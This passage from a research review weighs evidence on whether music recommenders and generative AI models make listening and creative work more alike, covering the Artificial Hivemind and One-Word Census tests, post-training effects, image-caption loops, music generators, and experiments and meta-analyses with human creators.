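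Holtz and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Lee and Hosanagar to the choice of metric. They measured categories of podcast, while earlier researchers had mostly measured sales of individual products. This can't be the whole explanation, because pooled diversity still rose when Holtz and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for individual podcasts.

The metric matters more for the within-person results, because both entropy and the individual Gini coefficient tend to show more diversity when someone consumes more items. The retailer's purchase-based recommendations increased purchases per buyer from 2.44 to 2.56, whereas Spotify's always takers streamed fewer podcasts. Some of the apparent difference in variety could therefore come from how much people consumed.

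The Spotify and retail experiments also could not capture much of the feedback that simulations predict, in which a system learns from choices it has influenced. Spotify set its podcast recommendations before the experiment began and did not update them. The retailer updated its recommendations every three days, but 77% of its visitors saw none, so the system learned mostly from people it had not influenced. In the Music Lab, each world had its own counts, so early choices could influence later ones. A service would have to train a separate model for each group, using only that group's behaviour, to reproduce this with a modern recommender. Otherwise, an experiment could underestimate how much a recommender concentrates listening in the long run.

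### Whether varied recommendations change taste

People's taste may also change in ways that a count of plays would miss. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, studied 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who neither knew electronic music well nor liked it much. Participants listened to a mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either highly diverse mixes or less diverse ones, and also followed both groups for four weeks before and four weeks after.

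In one study, diverse recommendations reportedly made people more open to electronic music and more curious about it, and the listening sessions weakened some of the participants' stereotypes about the genre. If these findings hold, a recommender could broaden people's tastes even when they play few of its unfamiliar suggestions at first.

Porcaro and colleagues paid people to take part, so participants might have finished unfamiliar mixes that they would skip on a streaming service. They also measured attitudes, and people can feel more open to a genre without playing more of it.

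### Did algorithms narrow musical diversity?

Algorithmic curation has probably made listening across the whole audience somewhat more diverse than charts, hit radio and editors' playlists would have. It may also have somewhat narrowed the range of music each person hears through recommendations.

Listening records give mixed evidence on whether recommendations narrow what each person listens to. On Spotify, most people's programmed listening was less varied than the listening they chose themselves, but on Deezer the heaviest users of algorithms had slightly more varied listening than people who chose their own music. The podcast and news experiments make some narrowing plausible when a system relies on personal history. However, none of the experiments above randomly changed people's music recommendations and then measured how varied their listening became, so the effect on a person's total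 listening is the least certain part of the answer.

**Between-person difference.** Personalised recommendations almost certainly make people's listening less alike than a shared playlist does, as they did for podcasts. But they may well make it more alike than if people chose entirely for themselves. The study of iTunes listeners found that recommendations increased the overlap between them, and the retailer's customers explored the same products. Even if such convergence occurred on Spotify, its national charts still grew more distinct.

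**Pooled diversity.** The evidence that algorithms spread attention beyond the biggest stars is better, though most of it is still indirect. Deezer's records show the same pattern as the Netflix experiment. Algorithms account for the smallest share of plays for the biggest stars and the largest share for moderately popular artists. The retail experiment is the main contrary evidence, but it compared an older kind of recommender with no recommendations. Popularity lists are usually a more realistic comparison, because few listeners would have chosen their music without charts, radio or playlists. Moderately popular musicians seem to have gained the most from algorithmic recommendations, while recommenders still have too little data on musicians with very few listeners to find their audience.

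## Tests of how alike AI models' outputs are

Generative AI could make works themselves more alike, apart from any effect recommender systems have on listening. The most direct way to check is to send the same requests to many models repeatedly and compare the answers before anyone edits or rejects them.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as writing a motto or a phone case advert, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They describe 25 of the models in detail. For each model and request, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the 50 answers, which was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

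Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both described the phone case with the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two other models gave the same nine-word motto, but both were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so this is weak evidence that different companies' models are converging.

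For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers from the 1,250 that the 25 models gave. On average, these came from about eight different models. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if it made no difference which model gave an answer. Nobody knows what number to expect from 25 human writers who each answered 50 times.

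### What a similarity of 0.8 means

The scores above 0.8 look alarming next to the original study's only comparison, pairs of answers drawn at random from all the requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. People's on-topic answers to the same request would also look homogeneous by this standard, because a random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. The current version of the paper calls the random-pair figure a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".

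For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the answers of 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. They found these pairs in two ways. For 50 requests, they used software to group answers with nearby embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, they had a language model label each answer's main idea.

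The median similarity between different ideas was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so two answers can pass the original threshold without sharing an idea.

In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, roughly two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. That test used a setting meant to make answers more varied, and similarity was at least as high with ordinary settings. The ratio is rough, partly because the 61% may refer to averages for each request instead of individual pairs. Still, it suggests that models repeat ideas, and that much of their similarity comes from answering the same question.

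This comparison can't replace a human baseline, and it could be wrong in either direction. Both answers in each pair come from models, so if models share a way of writing, their different ideas will score as more similar than two people's would, and the comparison will understate homogenization. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for this by comparing answers to unrelated requests, which were about as similar when they came from the same model (0.111) as when they came from different ones (0.109). But a shared style could still affect the scores when the topic is the same.

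However, the comparison leaves out every pair that shares an idea, and people repeat each other's ideas too. Suppose half of human answer pairs share an idea, and 90% of those pairs score above 0.8, along with 20% of the rest. Then 55% of human pairs would score above 0.8, almost as many as for the models. So the excess that Schaeffer and colleagues found could be real but no larger than the excess among people.

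### One dominant metaphor

The original study's most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers on a flat chart and described them as two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Drawing such a chart requires compressing the many numbers in each embedding into two. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with newer models and 12 topics, the two numbers kept only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers.

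They then had a language model label the comparisons in 2,150 of the original answers. Of these answers, 90.2% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The newer models described earlier also had one dominant comparison and many rare ones, though the river's share was lower, at 80.5%. This doesn't prove that models have become more varied, because the two sets contain different companies' models. The original description was therefore wrong, but one metaphor dominates even more than it suggested.

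The models already produce some rarer metaphors without any special effort, so rewording the request may be enough to get more of them. If models could produce only rivers and weavers, developers would have to retrain them to get anything else.

Time was also one of the least varied topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. But across all 12 topics, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was 0.805, consistent with the original study. By this measure, newer models' answers still seem to lack variety, though that may not always be a problem.

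### Comparisons with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. The first was to list unusual uses for a common object, such as a fork. The second was to produce a chain of up to 20 associations from a starting word. The third was to name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used only seven models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models wouldn't make the group look uniform. The table shows the average distance between two participants' answers, measured as one minus the answers' cosine similarity, so a higher number means more variety.

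| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Chain of associations | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The models' answers were much more alike than people's on every test. But each model was about as original as a person, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on the third. Reading one model's answers would therefore not reveal the lack of variety across models.

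The one-word row checks whether models' answers seem alike only because they are phrased alike. Wenger and Kenett conclude that phrasing has only a small effect, but the gap between models and people halves, from 0.28 to 0.14, when they count only one-word answers, so much of the original gap may come from wording. The remaining gap is still large, at 1.1 standard deviations.

If some human participants used a chatbot to answer, people would probably look more alike than they are. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspected bots and compared the remaining participants' answers with answers that people had given in person before chatbots were common. The two sets of answers were broadly similar in variety.

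They also found that five versions of Meta's Llama were about as different from one another (0.441) as unrelated models were (0.445). If this holds generally, switching to another company's chatbot may add no more variety than switching to another version of the same one. But the comparison involved so few models that it could easily have missed a difference.

The study later appeared in *PNAS Nexus* as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026). The original version covers models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

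### Name a tree

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) covers much newer models and doesn't use embeddings. The first version, from July 2026, tested 44 models, and the October version tested 105, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model received each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times, with an instruction to reply in one word. Two answers count as the same only if they are the same word, ignoring small differences such as plurals and spelling variants.

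In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the AI models' answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. When the request was just to pick a word, 46% of answers were "serendipity".

How common a word is doesn't explain this. Only 14 categories had a most popular answer that was also the one used most often in ordinary text. "Serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words that models picked.

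Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with lists that American students wrote around 2004. On average, the most popular answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first answers. Among the students, 31% named oak as their first tree. The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. For example, 14% of students named orange as their first fruit, but models named it in only three of 828 answers.

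These percentages pool repeated answers from each model but include only one first answer from each student. To correct for this, Parikh counted each model once, using its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

The comparison still has weaknesses. The students were listing as many examples as they could, which may have affected what they wrote first. They were also a narrow group, and a wider population would probably have given more varied answers. When students named a country, 66% chose the United States, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others. Students from many countries would have been much less likely to agree.

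Models that avoid the most popular answer mostly give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91% of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup. Models also give similar answers when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan.

The most conventional models were mainstream assistants from the major companies, and the least conventional had received only light post-training or had been trained to play characters. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while some recent Claude models became less so. Letting a model reason before it answers also seems to make it more conventional. Of the 25 models for which Parikh could turn reasoning off, 22 were more conventional with it on.

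This is the strongest evidence that different companies' models share the same default choices. It doesn't show whether their stories or songs are equally alike. A model that always answers "oak" when asked to name a tree could still write varied plots, and few people would mind getting the same answer to that question.

### Base models or post-training?

Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. Training on people's preferences comes later, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Researchers have often blamed this later stage for the loss of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Robert Kirk and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made outputs less diverse than fine-tuning on examples did.

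Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the sameness begins earlier, in the base model. They used Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to measure the similarity of answers from four open models after each stage of post-training. For most requests, the average similarity was already above 0.7 after fine-tuning on examples, and the later stages added little. This is weak evidence on its own, because Schaeffer and colleagues, using the same embedding model, found a similarity of about 0.7 between answers with different ideas.

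Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors are more convincing, because they count ideas. The researchers fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors but none about the five topics they planned to test. The model still favoured one comparison for each of four topics, which it can't have copied from the examples.

The researchers then added one example about each topic. When the example used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its new metaphors. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model didn't use that comparison. The model needed five to seven copies of an example before it used such an unlikely comparison.

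Finally, the researchers tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 gave varied answers when it completed a metaphor about time. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

So the base model already contains both the favourite and the variety. A base model may have learned its favourites partly from chatbots, if its training text included their answers. In that case, a cheerful opening line would lead it to imitate post-trained models. Fortier and colleagues didn't examine the training text, and they studied only five metaphor topics and fairly small base models.

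Parikh's results partly support them. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most popular one among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning on examples, then barely changed in the later stages. Some of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions. But when Parikh compared the probabilities the base model gave to about six popular answers per category, the most popular one already ranked first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

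The base model never picked "Serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned version picked it 14% of the time. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning only reveals what is already there. Fine-tuning may have amplified a very unlikely choice, but a user would have noticed no preference for it in the base model.

The studies also disagree about the later stages of training. Parikh cites work by Liu that traces the similarity among a single model's outputs to preference training, but notes that Liu used a different measure. The stages may well affect different aspects of the output, since a model can start overusing certain words early in training and lose variety in longer answers later.

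Later training can also make a model more varied. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 share the same base model, but one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's categories, while the other did so in only seven. The most plausible explanation is that an assistant's favourite answers come from its base model, and post-training determines how consistently it gives them. If so, developers have considerable control over how alike the answers are, even if they can't easily change which answer is the favourite.

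### Pictures and captions in a loop

All these tests look at a model's answers to a single request. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested what happens when models keep working from each other's output. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, made a picture from a sentence. Another model, LLaVA, described the picture in up to 50 words, and the image generator made the next picture from that description.

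The researchers ran this loop 700 times for 100 rounds each, starting from 100 very different sentences and varying how random the descriptions were. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, and Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music".

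This differs from model collapse because nobody retrained the models. The pictures drifted because each description left things out and the image generator filled the gaps with something typical. With other combinations of models, the pictures also drifted towards groups of similar images. The choice of describing model explained about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, while the choice of image generator explained almost none.

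The count of 12 groups is somewhat uncertain. When Hintze and colleagues analysed each level of randomness separately, they usually found 15 to 20 groups. Pooling all the runs should give at least as many, even if the same groups appear at every level. Some groups are also very broad, such as one that contains both landscapes and animals. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured dramatic scenes.

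The loop shows that models can lose variety without retraining, but it is a poor simulation of how people use them. A person who asks for a picture of a prime minister and gets one of a library can reject it or change the request, whereas no one in the experiment compared the result with the original idea. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in 1932 that people who pass stories along a chain from memory also change them towards what they expect. Hintze and colleagues note that drawings keep more of their variety when people can respond to each other, so the lack of feedback may explain the loss.

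Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026), in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, argue that it is short-sighted to draw the parallel with human storytelling when the models' training data mostly represent Western countries. Hintze and colleagues also suspect the training data, so the two groups disagree mainly about emphasis.

Safir and colleagues have evidence that the problem also occurs outside loops. They tried to recreate the Bangladeshi artist SM Sultan's paintings of rural life with the image generator DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 badly misrepresented everyday clothing and objects, even when the researchers wrote long descriptions or used the local language. A person in the loop can reject such pictures but can't always get an accurate one.

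### Music generators

Far fewer tests cover music. The most direct, *MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026), tested three open models: MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm. The researchers wrote requests using five methods and generated 10,000 instrumental clips for each combination of method and model, or 150,000 in all. They used software to measure features such as tempo, key, instruments and changes in loudness, and compared these with the same features in 10,000 tracks made by people.

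The models' music covered a narrower range than the human music. Depending on the model, they relied on certain tempos, failed to produce silences, or used standard band line-ups too often. The choice of model affected the music more than how the researchers wrote the requests, even though one method was to leave the request blank.

However, each model's outputs had their own recurring patterns. This differs from the results for text, where models from different companies often give the same answer. If music generators are less alike than text models, a musician could get more variety by switching between them, and the greatest risk of homogenization would come from everyone using the same one.

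The comparison with human music is imperfect. The human tracks came from Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed music. Keating and colleagues assume that commercial music is more varied, which would make the real gap larger, but they didn't test this. The human tracks, unlike the generated clips, could also include singing. MusicGen's clips had less time for a silence or a change in loudness because they lasted 30 seconds, while the others' lasted 90.

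The researchers wanted to include Google's Lyria, but usage limits prevented them from testing it at scale. There also seems to be no comparable test of the commercial services Suno and Udio. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) examines a large collection of music from both, but it analyses users' requests, tags and lyrics, not how similar the songs sound. We therefore know much less about whether AI songs are alike than about whether chatbots use similar metaphors.

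The evidence on non-Western music is also thin, but it suggests convergence on a few dominant styles. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) reports that music generators struggle with regional genres and make some of them sound closer to pop and rock. The training data is a likely reason, since about 86% of the hours in available music datasets are devoted mainly to music from the Global North, according to *Missing Melodies* (2024). Producers in the user study *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025) also worried about homogenization, because the tools handled subgenres and less-represented music poorly.

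A generator with this bias could still seem varied to each user. Suppose it makes a hundred quite different songs in each of two regional genres, but gives them all rock drums and guitars. The two genres become harder to tell apart, even though the songs within each may be as varied as before.

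## Experiments with people who create with AI

Even if every chatbot suggested the same river metaphor, writers could ignore it, combine it with something from their own lives, or look for something as unlike a river as possible. To find out what people do with AI's suggestions, researchers randomly assign some participants to create with AI and others without it, then compare how varied the finished work is. The group without AI also provides the human baseline that many tests of models lack.

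### Short stories with AI ideas

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran the experiment that set the pattern for this research. They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. A control group of 95 wrote without AI, 100 people could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Most of those with access requested at least one idea, but they couldn't change the wording of the request or paste the AI's text into their stories. Another 600 people each rated about six stories, without knowing which writers had access to AI.

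Readers found the stories more novel when the writer had access to AI. On a nine-point scale, access to one AI idea raised novelty by 0.21 points (5.4%), and five raised it by 0.31 points (8.1%). With five ideas, readers also rated the stories better written and more enjoyable. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test beforehand. High scorers wrote well-rated stories with or without AI.

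Doshi and Hauser then measured the cosine similarity between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, and multiplied it by 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72 points. Different writers' stories became more alike, but because each person wrote only one story, the experiment can't show whether any one writer's work became less varied.

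To judge whether 0.87 points is a lot, Doshi and Hauser compare it with the range of scores in the control group, where the highest and lowest were 8.10 points apart. The two increases are 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. But a range depends on only two stories, and it tends to grow as more people take part. If the control group's scores followed a bell curve, a range of 8.10 among 95 stories would imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so each increase would be roughly half a standard deviation. On that estimate, a random AI-assisted story would score higher than a random control story 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

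The stories were also about four points more similar to an AI idea than the control group's stories were. The control group's stories had an average similarity of 82.85 to ideas their writers had never seen, probably in large part because the stories and ideas shared a topic. The stories written with AI ideas may have stayed fairly different from one another because GPT-4 gave writers different ideas. If it had given everyone the same plot, we would expect the stories to be much more alike.

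Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers end up with a narrower range of stories. But nobody in the experiment lost anything by writing a story like someone else's, so it doesn't test the prediction of Raghavan's model, described earlier, that people will avoid each other's ideas when duplicates earn less.

Other early studies looked at people who worked more closely with a model. According to Dong and Yakura, different users' work became more alike when they co-wrote with a language model (Padmakumar and He, 2024) or brainstormed with one (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024). Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* describes similar research by Gideon Nave, Christian Terwiesch and others, in which ChatGPT improved individual ideas but made a group's ideas more similar.

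### When the alternative is other people's ideas

The largest of these experiments found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person saw some example ideas and ranked them by creativity. In the control condition, the examples were the six latest ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, ChatGPT supplied a few or many of the examples. Each new answer became an example for the next person, and after 20 people the chain started again.

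In the control condition, ideas became more alike as the chains went on. The median distance between them fell by 0.39 points per turn on a 100-point scale, or about 7 points over a full chain. When people saw many AI ideas, the distance didn't fall, and their ideas were more varied overall than the control group's. Seeing only a few AI ideas made little or no difference. Creativity, as scored by software trained on human ratings, didn't differ between conditions.

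The two experiments probably had different results because they compared AI with different things. Doshi and Hauser's control group wrote alone, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group copied from one another to some extent. AI ideas can therefore make people's work more alike than if they worked independently, but more varied than if they saw only each other's ideas. The effect of recommender systems also depends on what they replace.

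How people encountered the AI may matter too. In the chains, participants saw AI ideas they had not asked for, mixed with human ones. Doshi and Hauser's writers requested an idea when they needed one, which probably made them more likely to build on it. Labelling the AI ideas made no overall difference in the chains, although people who considered themselves less creative borrowed less from AI when they knew the source.

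ChatGPT's ideas added variety because they came from outside the chain. If most participants already used ChatGPT for their own ideas, more of its suggestions would add less that was new, so this isn't evidence that AI could keep a whole culture varied in the same way.

### When AI supplies the idea and when it supplies the wording

Dong and Yakura's March 2026 experiment separates help with ideas from help with wording. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class or a messy room, each with a short explanation. One group worked without AI. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphors, and GPT-4o suggested only how to explain them. To stop people from using other AI tools, the researchers ended the session of anyone who switched browser tabs twice.

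The table shows the average cosine similarity between each metaphor and the centre of the others written about the same experience in the same condition. A higher number means less variety.

| | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Dong and Yakura found that metaphors became clearly more alike only when AI suggested them. But when they measured each metaphor together with its explanation, work was more alike in both AI groups, whether AI suggested ideas or polished the writing, than in the group without AI. AI polishing seems to leave people's ideas varied while making their wording more similar, much as Sourati and colleagues found in existing texts.

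The non-native speakers' advantage in variety, mentioned earlier, was smaller with AI's metaphors, but a direct test of whether the gap had shrunk was inconclusive (p = 0.28). The smaller gap could easily be due to chance, so we can't conclude from it that AI's metaphors erased the advantage.

AI's suggestions also improved weak metaphors more than strong ones. Among native speakers, ratings for novelty and surprise rose by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 points near the top. Non-native speakers' ratings rose only near the bottom. Dong and Yakura conclude that AI improves the weakest work but not the best. That fits the non-native speakers better than the native speakers, whose best metaphors also improved.

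That pattern makes it less likely that writers will avoid AI's ideas voluntarily. Writers whose own ideas score badly have the most to gain from a suggestion, and they have little reason to care that the pool of ideas becomes narrower. A publisher who wants one outstanding metaphor out of a thousand has more reason to care, because it needs a few exceptional ideas more than a better average.

### Can simulated people replace real ones?

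A company that values human variety might try to get it more cheaply by asking a model to play many different people. Dong and Yakura tested this approach by writing a persona for each participant, based on details such as age, education and first language. They then gave the same metaphor tasks to GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b.

Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool, including the pool of people who had used AI's metaphors. Claude came closest, with 75.3% of the diversity of people who wrote without AI. Giving a model personas with varied biographies may therefore not make its answers as varied as real people's.

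The researchers tried to make the simulated answers more varied. When personas wrote in the first languages of the people they represented and then translated their answers into English, GPT-4o mini's similarity score fell from 0.698 to 0.606. Claude scored lower, at 0.528, but people who used AI's ideas scored lower still, at about 0.457. The researchers also raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Similarity fell, then levelled off at about 0.50. Only GPT-4o mini at the highest temperature scored below that, and about one in seven of the words it produced was gibberish.

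This is good evidence against replacing a group of writers with a list of personas, but weaker evidence that models can't produce the variety at all. The models answered as each persona separately, so they had no record of the metaphors they had already used. Requesting a hundred different metaphors at once might work better. The models in the test were also not the strongest available by the end of 2026.

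### Whose style people move towards

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the autocomplete experiment mentioned earlier, in which Indian participants' writing moved towards American style. The 118 participants, from India and the United States, completed writing tasks that drew on their own culture. About half of those from each country wrote with AI suggestions, and the rest wrote without them.

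The suggestions changed how Indian participants wrote as well as what they wrote about. AI also saved the American participants more effort than it saved the Indian participants, perhaps because its suggestions were closer to what Americans already wanted to write.

Indian writers may therefore have gained less from the AI and lost more. A writer in Delhi who accepts a suggestion may save time on a sentence but lose a detail that an Indian reader would have recognised, whereas an American may lose very little because the suggestion resembles what they would have written anyway.

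By contrast, Dong and Yakura found that non-native speakers' ideas stayed varied when AI only polished the explanations. The results may differ because the help came at different stages. Autocomplete can suggest what comes next while someone is still deciding what to say, so it can influence both content and style. Dong and Yakura's writers had chosen a metaphor before they saw any suggestions.

### After people stop using AI

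If AI changes how people think, their work might stay more alike after they stop using it. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students for a week and contacted them again on day 30. Everyone worked without AI on the first and last days of the week. On the five days in between, 31 students used ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. Each day, all the students listed unusual uses for an object and worked on a product problem, such as new functions for VR glasses.

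The ChatGPT group's ideas scored higher while they had access to it, but most of that advantage was gone by day 7. The similarity of their answers to the object task was slower to disappear:

| | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, before ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, without ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, without ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 |

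Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's effect on variety outlasts its effect on creativity. If they are right, taking the tool away would not immediately restore the lost variety.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weak, though. We would expect a lingering habit to fade, but the gap was larger on day 30 than on day 7. The object was different each time, and day 30 had only one task, about a sponge, so the larger gap may reflect how these participants responded to a sponge. They also did the day-30 task in a follow-up survey rather than a laboratory session, so it would have been harder to be sure that nobody used a chatbot.

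The researchers report that the day-30 difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.001), but this may overstate the certainty. They compared each person's answers with everyone else's in the group, so one student with unusual ideas can lower dozens of similarity scores at once. An ordinary significance test would treat those scores as separate pieces of evidence.

Another of their measures, the area each group's answers covered when placed on a map, gives less support for a lasting effect. On day 7, both groups covered 0.22. On day 30, the ChatGPT group covered 0.15 and the control group 0.23, but the ChatGPT group had also covered only 0.15 on day 1, before anyone used ChatGPT. A lasting effect is plausible, since people remember ideas they have seen, but establishing it would take a larger experiment with several tasks at each follow-up.

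### What the studies show together

The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer combines 61 measurements from 19 studies. A conference paper on it, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, which means AI raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation.

If similarity scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.334 means that a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would have a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen work made without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The two groups' curves would overlap by about 87%. This difference is probably too small for a teacher to notice in 20 essays, but an organisation that reads 20,000 could measure it.

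If AI makes two random stories slightly more alike on average, they will still be only slightly more alike when a million people use it. But more people would then be drawn to the same few ideas, and we can't learn from experiments with a few hundred people whether the rarest ideas would disappear.

In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) estimated a much larger loss of diversity, at 0.86 standard deviations (g = −0.86). On the same assumption, the AI-assisted work would be the less diverse of the two about 73% of the time. They also found that AI raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations.

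The full review by Holzner and colleagues covers 28 studies, but its diversity estimate uses only six measurements from four of them. Two of the six come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and share a control group, so they aren't fully independent. Another of the four studies probably doesn't belong in the estimate because, judging by its title and the 60 models it used, it compared stories by people with stories by AI, not people who worked with AI with people who worked without it. Without the most extreme of the six measurements, the average is −0.66. The review includes the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues elsewhere but leaves it out of the diversity estimate, which might otherwise have been smaller.

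The studies' results also differ by far more than chance would explain. Holzner and colleagues attribute 93.7% of the variation between their six results to real differences between studies. This makes an average less useful, because one number can't describe AI's effect on brainstorms, short stories and research proposals alike.

The type of task seems to explain some of the variation. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the largest effects when people had to solve a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of such a problem, in contrast to listing creative uses for a paperclip. There are fewer sensible ways to improve a bus service than to use a paperclip, so people may find it harder to disregard a plausible suggestion from AI.

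Publication bias may also inflate the estimates, because researchers may be more likely to publish a striking loss of diversity than a finding of no loss. De Rooij and Biskjaer report that this doesn't explain their result, although tests on only 19 studies can miss a moderate bias. Holzner and colleagues had too few diversity results to test for it. The smaller estimate of about a third of a standard deviation is therefore the better guide, but it could still be somewhat too high.

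The cause of the convergence is less certain than the effect. People may fixate on the first idea they see, or different people may receive similar ideas and develop them independently. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of this research, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish a single mechanism. The explanation matters because, if people fixate on the first idea, AI could narrow their work even if its suggestions were highly varied.

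### Older models, short tasks and almost no music

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4, Ashkinaze and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and even Dong and Yakura's participants in 2026 worked with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Newer models could have a larger or smaller effect, since the answers of some have become more conventional in Parikh's one-word tests and those of others less so.

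People also use AI differently now. A writer who got three sentences from GPT-4 still had to write the story, but someone today can ask for a complete draft and change a few words. If many people did that, their stories would probably be about as alike as the models' own. But a writer who spends an hour discussing their childhood with a chatbot may end up with something very personal. An experiment with one fixed request can't measure which of these uses is more common.

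Few of the participants were professional artists, and they had little at stake. Doshi and Hauser's participants wrote only eight sentences, while a novelist may spend months moving away from a first idea. Doshi and Hauser suggest the effect could be weaker in longer stories, because a short suggestion would influence less of the text.

Music is almost entirely missing from this research. Dolan notes that de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis did not adequately represent music tools, and none of the experiments above asked anyone to write a song. The results for stories and metaphors may carry over to lyrics, but we have much less reason to expect the same for sound. Musicians might converge less than writers if they use different generators, given the differences that Keating and colleagues found. But someone who can't play an instrument may find it harder to change a generated track than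 a generated sentence, and so keep more of what the AI made.

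## Signs of convergence in published work since 2022

People who publish petitions, news reports or research papers choose whether to use AI and want to win over readers, unlike most participants in experiments. To test whether such work has become more alike, researchers usually compare texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. But the release date was the same for everyone, so any other change around that time could also explain a difference.

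### Stories, local news and abstracts

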